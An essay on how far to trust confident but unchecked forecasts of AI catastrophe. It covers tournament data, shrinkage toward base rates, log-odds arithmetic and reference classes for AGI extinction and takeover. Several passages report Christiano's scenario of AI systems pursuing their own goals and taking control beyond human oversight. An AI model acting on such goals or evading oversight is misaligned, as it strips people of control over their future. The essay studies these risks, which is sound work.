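# How much weight to give confident intuitions about AI that cannot be checked

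## Why long-run judgements about AI cannot be checked against a record

Nobody has seen an artificial intelligence take control of a country or end the human species, so anyone who puts a probability on such an event relies heavily on judgement. Decisions about how fast to build AI and how much to spend on making it safe depend on those judgements. Experts hold confident but contradictory views about where AI leads, and no record of past cases shows whose judgement deserves trust. Forecasters, philosophers and grant-makers have proposed several procedures for using such judgements. These procedures all start from disagreements like the one measured in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts.

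### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Each participant first forecast alone. Experts then worked in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. The organisers next merged the teams, and in the last round each team read other teams' forecasts and revised its own. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage,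 producing about five million words. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

Extinction from AI, in the tournament's wording, meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the world population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered:

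| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Disagreement within each group is much wider. In the tournament's raw data, some superforecasters' answers differ from others' by a factor of billions, and most of the AI experts' answers range from one in a thousand to near certainty.

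*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments and the two sides exchanged them for four months. Uneven participation may be part of the reason. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and several participants wrote in the comments that the work had worn them down.

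Different expectations about how capable AI would become explain little of the gap. The experts expected a system to meet a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a chance of 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference.

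### Two views from November 2026

Four years and several generations of AI models later, the disagreement is much the same. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the standard method for training AI models on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He found it hard to put a number on the risk, but offered "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the risk will be lower because governments will slow development down. A week later he told Patel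 (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

The day after that first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and set out the world view behind it. They too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than the technology will. They use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks, and observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this belief with the industry's chief executives. They differ from Christiano more in how they picture the future than in the probabilities they assign, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere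 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

Both sides give reasons. Christiano argues that AI could speed up its own development, that security at the leading companies is too weak to keep a dangerous system from leaking or being stolen, and that oversight is too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. Kapoor and his co-authors cite their own tests, in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers flatly rejected the resulting papers.

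Christiano's view and that of Kapoor and colleagues are both reasoned, but both rest on untested judgement at key steps. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course, an estimate that is not based on a count of similar cases. The rejected papers show what agents could not do when the reviewers read them, but not how long human institutions would slow down much stronger agents. On that question, Kapoor and colleagues are also relying on judgement.

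### What a record would supply

An intuition, as used here, is a judgement that someone feels confident about without being able to fully state their reasons. It is unvalidated if nobody has compared judgements of that kind with outcomes on enough similar questions to show how accurate they are. An unvalidated intuition can still be correct, so either Christiano or his opponents may be entirely right.

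One tournament question, about extinction from causes outside human control such as asteroid impacts, shows how a record helps forecasters. They can use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For asteroids, the reference class is the impacts of the last several million years. Experts put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%, and superforecasters gave nearly the same figure. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger concludes that experts are not simply more alarmed about everything. He is right about asteroids, but temperament does seem to matter elsewhere, since participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological threats. There are no past cases of an AI takeover, and anyone who uses a related reference class has to argue that its cases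 are comparable.

Without a base rate, one might still trust an expert's intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions worked. Despite their opposite starting points, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues an expert can notice reliably indicate particular outcomes. The expert must also have practised in it for a long time, with feedback clear and prompt enough to learn those regularities.

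One-off, distant AI outcomes meet neither condition. Christiano told his Toronto audience that recent months had brought roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. His reading of those cues may be good, but nobody has watched such a sequence to its end and learned which signs precede a takeover and which come to nothing. AI systems also change so quickly that a regularity learned on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Most forecasters will get no feedback on a forecast about 2100 during their working lives. A researcher who has trained AI models for fifteen years has had plenty of feedback on that work, but foreseeing what the world will do with far stronger models is a different task.

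Superforecasters are hardly better placed than experts. Their record covers questions that resolved within about two years, and Karger notes that most of the evidence on forecasting comes from events with a probability between 20% and 80%. A risk of a fraction of a percent over eight decades is far outside both ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found no clear overall difference in accuracy between the two groups on the 38 short-run tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

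Humanity's survival to 2101 would do little to show which forecasts of extinction were better. A forecaster who put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% gave survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who put it at 3% gave survival 97%. The first probability is 1.027 times the second, so survival would shift the odds between the two forecasts by less than 3%. Telling them apart would take something like a hundred independent worlds. If all hundred survived, the evidence would favour the lower forecast by about 14 to 1. We can observe only one world, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

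Christiano's three-year claim is easier to check, because a 50% chance of takeover is far from 1%. Three years without a takeover would roughly double the odds that someone who had said 1% was right rather than someone who had said 50%. But his estimate assumes development at full speed, so if governments slow it down, the outcome won't test his claim.

The tournament's organisers could not score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against events, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. Those who did well at this gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting events, that is a reason to favour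 the lower estimates. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but no conclusive evidence for long-range ones. The scores may also reflect familiarity. Superforecasters beat experts by predicting other superforecasters better, and they are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Confidence cannot make up for the missing record because, as Kahneman and Klein warn, people can feel just as sure of an intuition that no experience has trained. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they suggest that people look harder for confirming evidence when the result is less likely to embarrass them. The figures can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public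 about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much smaller the effect would be.

### Accepting, discounting and discarding

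The weight a reader gives a judgement is how far it moves her from the estimate she would otherwise hold. For example, a reader who would put the chance of some AI disaster at 2% on other grounds might hear an expert with no relevant record say 40%. She could accept the expert's figure and move to 40%, discard it and stay at 2%, or discount it and move part of the way. Moving a quarter of the way would bring her to 11.5%.

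The lack of a record is a reason to discount the expert's judgement but not to discard it, because the judgement may still carry some information. A reader who discards the expert's 40% is also left with her own 2%, which may be no better founded.

How much weight people give a risk in a decision also depends on more than how likely they think it is. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one from AI. Asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. A person can therefore assign a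 risk a low probability and still act on it. Somebody convinced that a risk is high has no reason to spend money on it if they think money cannot reduce it.

The procedures for setting these weights require different things of the person judging. Shrinkage moves an estimate part of the way toward a base rate, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. Where experts can name the signs that matter but combine them inconsistently, a simple formula can combine them instead. An explicit model splits the forecast into steps, puts a number on each and combines the numbers by a stated rule, though critics object that it only restates the same intuitions in figures. If rival long-run views imply different predictions for the next year or two, the results give some ground for trusting one view over another. Someone wary of relying on a single chain of reasoning can weigh the conclusions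 from several perspectives and cap the influence of the least reliable. A donor who cannot rank the competing world views can divide the money among them.

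## The arithmetic of moving an intuition toward a base rate

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department, describes five steps for correcting a forecast that someone feels sure of. It illustrates them with a publisher guessing how many copies a new book will sell.

The publisher first chooses a reference class, such as other books on the same topic, and finds or estimates its average sales, which are 4,000 copies. Then she uses what she knows about this manuscript to guess that it will sell 12,000. Next she judges how closely guesses like hers track outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky express this as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they track sales perfectly. Finally, she starts from the class average and moves toward her guess by the fraction ρ. If ρ is 0.6, she ends at 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

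A publisher can calculate ρ if she has kept records. Otherwise, she can ask herself how often she would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If her answer is 80%, a rough estimate of ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Kahneman and Tversky warn that such self-assessments can run too high, because people remember their striking successes and think in hindsight that events were easy to predict. They also admit that nobody had tested the procedure systematically.

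The correction is necessary because people tend to match their forecast to their impression. An editor who likes a manuscript more than 95% of those she has read will predict sales in the top 5%, which would make sense only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. An objection that bears directly on AI is that a forecaster who follows the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but answer that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by mislabeling many ordinary ones as exceptional.

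### The weight, and why nobody knows it

Statisticians have a standard formula for how far to move. Suppose the true values in a reference class vary around an average m with variance τ², and a judge's estimate x equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ². If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is m + w(x − m), where

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w depends on how large the judge's errors are compared with the real differences between cases. If the typical error is as large as the typical difference, w is 0.5. If the error is twice as large, w drops to 0.2.

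For a judge of this kind, w equals ρ², not ρ. Her random errors make her estimates vary more than the true values do, so she has to pull them further back toward the average than the editor who matches forecasts to impressions. When ρ is 0.6, the editor moves 60% of the way from the average to the intuitive estimate, and the noisy judge moves only 36%, to 6,880 copies. Two people who predict equally well can therefore need different corrections if they make different kinds of errors.

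Finding σ² requires comparing a judge's estimates with outcomes on a fair number of similar questions. Without outcomes, we can measure the total variance of the estimates, τ² + σ², but not how much comes from each term. A judge whose estimates vary widely may be seeing real differences or making large mistakes. For an unvalidated intuition, w could therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the formula gives the direction of the correction but not its size.

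### From 2% toward 50%

Suppose an expert with no relevant record puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 50%, and the base rate is 2%. (It is hard to know where a figure like 2% could come from.) The bell-curve model fits probabilities poorly because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. One remedy is to convert them to log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 2% is odds of 1/49. Their natural logarithms are 0 and −3.89. Moving halfway to the base rate gives −1.95, which is odds of 1/7, or a probability of 12.5%.

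A reader could also skip the logarithms and average the two percentages. The results differ a great deal:

| Weight on the expert | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 40% |

A weight tells us very little without the rule used to combine the intuition with the base rate. Two readers can disagree sharply about how reliable the expert is, one choosing 0.5 and the other 0.2, and still both reach about 12% because they used different rules. If both choose 0.2 but use different rules, their estimates can differ by almost a factor of three.

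The two rules reflect different ideas of how the expert might be wrong. A plain average suits a reader who sees a 20% chance that the expert has the right picture of the world, and who otherwise learns nothing from him. Averaging in log-odds suits a reader who thinks the expert has noticed real evidence but may have overrated its strength. If the base rate were one in a million instead of 2%, a weight of 0.2 on the expert would still give 10% with the plain average, but about one in 63,000 with log-odds. A tiny base rate hardly affects the plain average, so using it for very small probabilities makes sense only if the reader sees a one-in-five chance that the expert is right.

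### The expert's statement as evidence

The reader can also treat the expert's statement as evidence. She then multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely such a person is to say 50% if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A ratio of 2 turns odds of 1/49 into 2/49, or about 4%. A ratio of 7 gives 12.5%, the same as a weight of 0.5 in log-odds. To reach the expert's own 50%, she needs a ratio of 49, so she would have to believe that people like him are 49 times as likely to say this when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not.

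Nobody can count those worlds, but the question leads the reader to consider why people in a given position say what they say. In AI, much of the answer is selection. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to take up AI safety as a career, and might give a high figure whether or not the danger is real. As an invented example, if 60% of safety researchers would say 50% or more when the danger is real and 40% would say it when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and the reader moves from 2% to 3%. An expert who entered the field unworried and changed her mind deserves more attention. If 10% of such people would become worried when the danger is real and only 2% when it is not, the ratio is 5 and the reader moves from 2% to 9%. Selection also weakens reassurance from people who build AI, since anyone who expects the work to end in disaster has a reason to leave.

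The expert views that reach a reader have also been selected. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying a book on the dangers of AI, quotes eleven prominent figures, several of whom put the risk at 50% or higher. All eleven had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Suppose 30% of experts would say at least 50% if the catastrophe were coming, and 10% would if it were not. Hearing this from an expert picked at random gives a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the reader from 2% to about 6%. But if someone searches thirty experts for one who says it, and the thirty form their views independently, the search succeeds almost every time if the catastrophe is coming and 96% of the time if it is not. The ratio is then 1.04, and the reader should stay at 2%. The same page also cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of AI conferences, in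 which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The survey is better evidence because it includes sceptics as well as people who are alarmed, though it covers only those who chose to answer.

Many experts together can also carry much less information than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. They read the same papers and learn from one another. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the error variance of the average of n experts is

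σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as experts are added. Suppose each expert deserves a weight of 0.2 and their average estimate is 50%. If their errors were independent, a hundred experts would together deserve a weight of 0.96, which would move the reader's estimate from 2% to 46% when averaged in log-odds. If r is 0.5, the same hundred move it only to about 7%, and the first ten account for nearly all of that change.

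The experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Combining the two groups' forecasts would not have removed this shared error.

### What can be measured before the outcome

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. Kahneman and Klein observe that people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions, at least one of which must be wrong. According to a passage quoted in *Guessing means*, a set of university course notes, such inconsistency can only lower a judge's accuracy.

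A judge's consistency also puts a ceiling on w. Her error has a stable part, which she repeats every time, and a random part, which varies between occasions. If she answers a set of similar questions twice, the correlation between her two sets of answers measures the share of their variance that is not random. That share includes both real differences between the cases and her stable errors, so w cannot exceed it. If the correlation is 0.6, w is at most 0.6, and, working in log-odds, an estimate of 50% can move the reader from 2% to no more than 17%. Perfect consistency would raise the ceiling to 1, but it would not show that she is accurate, because she could be repeating the same errors.

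A related test is to change the wording of a question. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Different people answered each version, so the 69-year gap does not measure any one person's inconsistency, but it shows that this group's forecasts can depend heavily on wording that should hardly matter.

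Newer surveys have the same problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys 339 experts every month. One question asks about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the question asks what share of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would write 30%, whether they are almost certain of that or think it only slightly more likely than not. If some panelists answered the question as worded and others gave a probability, part of their disagreement comes from how they read the question rather than from their views about AI.

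The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in both the first and the eighth survey. They rated how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, like the printing press. In the eighth survey, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a wide margin on a scale where the average answer is close to 8. Real news arrived between the surveys, so not every change is noise. But some answers rose and others fell, whereas news that everyone read the same way would have pushed them in one direction.

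#### Disagreement within and between experts

For many questions, each expert on the panel gives a central estimate plus low and high figures, each with a 25% chance that the truth lies beyond it. The institute fits a curve to each expert's answers and pools the curves. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variance comes from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts. On the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030, for example, the middle half of the experts' central estimates runs from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own range is almost as wide, from 9% to 28%.

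The 49% measures the doubt that experts express, not how much they would contradict themselves if asked again, so it gives no ceiling of the kind that repeated answers do. The disagreement between them is more useful, because of an exact identity:

average squared error of the experts = variance between the experts + squared error of their average.

Suppose two experts forecast 10% and 30%. The variance between them is 100. If the truth turns out to be 20%, their average is right and their average squared error is 100. If the truth is 50%, their errors are 40 and 20 points, and their average squared error is 1,000, of which 900 comes from the error in their average. The variance between experts can be measured now, and their average squared error can't be smaller than it, which limits how much weight a typical expert can deserve. The error in their average can't be measured until the outcome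 is known, and all the experts could be wrong even if they agreed perfectly.

The panel's split also suggests overconfidence. If the experts' stated doubts matched their real errors, the within-expert variance would on average equal the sum of the two terms on the right of the identity, disagreement and shared error. But within-expert variance is 49% of the total, slightly less than the 51% that comes from disagreement alone. The general public does worse, with only 37% of the variance within individual forecasts. The calculation depends on the curves the institute fitted, so a small shortfall means little. Still, it is consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time.

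These figures come from questions about the years up to 2040, and most of the answers will eventually be checkable. The 2022 tournament's experts gave probabilities of extinction ranging from one in a thousand to near certainty, and that disagreement implies a much larger minimum error.

### Bold claims and picked winners

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same arithmetic to argue that donors should not take rough calculations of how much good a gift would do at face value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he combined the calculation with a prior, the estimate one would make before seeing it, and weighted each by the inverse of its variance. This is equivalent to the formula for w. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

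Karnofsky's simplest example is a beer-rating website. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, then averages them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 4.0, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9. The number of reviews shows how reliable the rating is, but a calculation about a charity or an expert's feeling about AI comes with no such number.

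His most striking result is that, beyond a certain point, a bolder claim counts for less. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X on evidence so weak that the error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a philosophy blog post, endorsed the analysis as support for treating a rough probability that some future technology will destroy the world differently from a well-established probability of an asteroid strike.

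That extension needs care, because the result depends on an error that grows as fast as the claim and on a prior that makes extreme values extraordinarily rare. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under Karnofsky's post, agreed that one should adjust estimates toward a prior but denied that a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, was the right prior for such cases. Probabilities also have an upper limit, unlike a claimed number of lives. The result is a reason to be suspicious when someone multiplies a small chance by trillions of future people, but it is little help in judging whether 50% or 2% is nearer the truth.

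Karnofsky did not think people should usually make this adjustment by formula. He thought his brain drew on many reference classes at once, and that a prior built only from what he could name and justify might be much less accurate than his intuition. He preferred to present an intuition as an intuition and let others challenge it. He also objected to ad hoc discounts, such as multiplying an estimate by 10% to be safe, because their size isn't based on the strength of the evidence. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean using one intuition to decide how much to discount another, and nobody has validated either.

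Shrinkage matters even more when someone has chosen an estimate because it was the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people estimate the value of several options without bias and take the one that looks best, they should expect it to be worth less than they estimated. The option that looks best tends to be one whose value they overestimated. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook illustration in which every option has a true value of 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options appears to be worth 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of thirty about 2. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes the similarity to the winner's curse in auctions and contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated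 the costs.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is to shrink each estimate toward a prior before choosing. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share one prior, the same option still wins and only the expectations fall. When reliability differs, the ranking can change. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation (τ) of 1, an estimate of 5 with a standard error (σ) of 2 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 2.4. A donor choosing between AI risk and malaria similarly compares a large, uncertain estimate with a smaller, firmer one. The remedy still requires σ for both estimates, and σ is unknown for AI risk.

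### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has publicly made this kind of adjustment. In 2024 he said that he personally put the existential risk from AI above 50%, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. Others have since reported the two figures separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes "more than 50 percent" without the adjustment, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

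Hinton described no formula, but a simple one reproduces his result. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Averaging 50% and 3% in log-odds gives 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, whereas a plain average gives 26.5%. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions differ and his own figure was above 50%. Still, it suggests he made a large adjustment, roughly what someone would make if they trusted a typical colleague's judgement as much as their own.

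However, Hinton moved toward other people's opinions, not toward a count of past cases. His colleagues' intuitions are as unvalidated as his own. Adjusting toward them can correct errors peculiar to him, but not errors the whole field shares.

It also matters which of Hinton's numbers a reader uses. If she averages his 10% to 20% with his colleagues' estimates, she counts the colleagues twice, because that figure already reflects their views. If she shrinks it again because he is only one fallible expert, she may discount him twice for the same reason. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about shrinkage, makes the general point that an estimate needs no further correction if it already falls back on prior expectations wherever evidence is missing. Hinton's figure above 50% is the better input for a reader who plans to combine estimates herself, because it is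 closer to what he concluded on his own. Few experts say whether their estimates already account for other people's views. Hinton puts little trust in either of his numbers. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities".

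## Choosing a base rate for an event without close precedent

Anyone who adjusts an intuition about AI toward a base rate must first find one, and where to look is not obvious. Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the rates in those classes differ. An insurer can compare a driver with people in the same city, people of the same age or people who own the same model of car. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. It rarely matters to the insurer, who has data on many accidents in each class and gets similar answers from all of them.

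For AI, different reference classes give very different base rates. A system more capable than people could count as a new technology, and no technology has wiped out humanity. It could also count as a more intelligent species, and about half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out after humans arrived.

### Five classes for extinction

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes like these and worked out rates for each. His subject is superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across virtually all intellectual work. These are his extinction figures for the first fifty years after such a system appears:

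| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far (none) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
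| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The reference class problem comes up again within each row. Freitas-Groff included three figures from the megafauna record, each based on a different reference class. Counting only humans gives 50%. Averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, since he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

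For inventions, he started from a standard prior for an unknown rate. Under that prior, if n inventions have not caused an extinction, the probability that the next one will is 1/(2 + 2n). Ten broad categories of threatening invention give 1/22, or 4.5%. If he counts individual inventions instead, n is much larger and the answer is about 0.5%. The two answers differ only in the unit of counting, since the history is the same. He regards these figures as something like an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know about how hard it is to kill all humans.

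To combine the classes, he gave the most weight to species and the next most to other extinction threats. He averaged the rates in the two ways compared earlier, using a weighted arithmetic mean of the rates and a geometric mean of the odds. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure.

The same classes with the same weights give about 4% by one method and 0.03% by the other, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Shrinking an expert's estimate of 50% halfway toward the base rate in log-odds gives 17% if the base rate is 4%, but 1.7% if it is 0.03%.

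Other ways of reading and combining the classes widen the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI doesn't rest on speculation alone, but that most classes do not support a better-than-even chance of doom. He calls the exercise rough and invites readers to change his weights. It also contains slips. The geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the largest estimate he lists for that class, apparently because he carried over a ten-year maximum into the fifty-year table. He also labels the results as risks by 2070, although the tables assume that superhuman AGI arrives.

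### Why control and extinction come apart

Freitas-Groff's priors for AI control over the resources humans now use range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. These are much higher than the priors for extinction.

There is good reason to expect a gap, since extinction requires nearly everyone to die, whereas a powerful agent can take over a large share of the world's resources and leave the previous users alive. Government spending in the United States, for example, is 44% of GDP, and the population is still alive. He uses governments and corporations as one of his reference classes for control, arguing that an organisation of many people is in some sense more intelligent than any one of them.

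But part of the gap comes from which classes he used for which outcome. He used governments and corporations only for control, and asteroids only for extinction. He used newly capable species for both, and within that class the gap disappears. The arithmetic means are 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control, and the geometric mean is lower for control too. So for someone who thinks of AI mainly as a new species, his figures don't support the idea that control is much more likely than extinction.

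The two numbers also measure different things, since the extinction figure is a probability and most of the control figures are shares. A share of 20% could mean that AI will certainly run a fifth of the economy or that it has a one in five chance of running all of it. Some of that control might be harmless or even welcome, since one of the classes projects how much work machines will automate. Freitas-Groff places the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes humanity permanently losing power over its future, between the two ranges.

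### Counting years without success

A record of failures can also supply a base rate. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used such a record to estimate when AGI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had yet succeeded.

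The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, so after n failures in a row the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is too high for an ambitious research project.

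Davidson therefore chose the first year's probability himself. If it is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is 1/(N + n). The chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

His central choice for N was 300, which implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next 16 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

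Reference classes can help in choosing N. Davidson listed eleven major goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he took 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a first-year probability below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The conjectures had the best data, but he trusted them least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. More generally, classes with good records tend to resemble AI least.

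He also varied what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the field has grown faster than research in general. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system, the chance is 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a late starting date, around when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain. He put 30% of the initial weight on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an overall chance of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

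A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly state. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenient way to generate a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take, and need not be real. His choice of inputs also affects the results more than the model of repeated trials does. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the inputs still rest on judgement.

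#### The inputs since 2021

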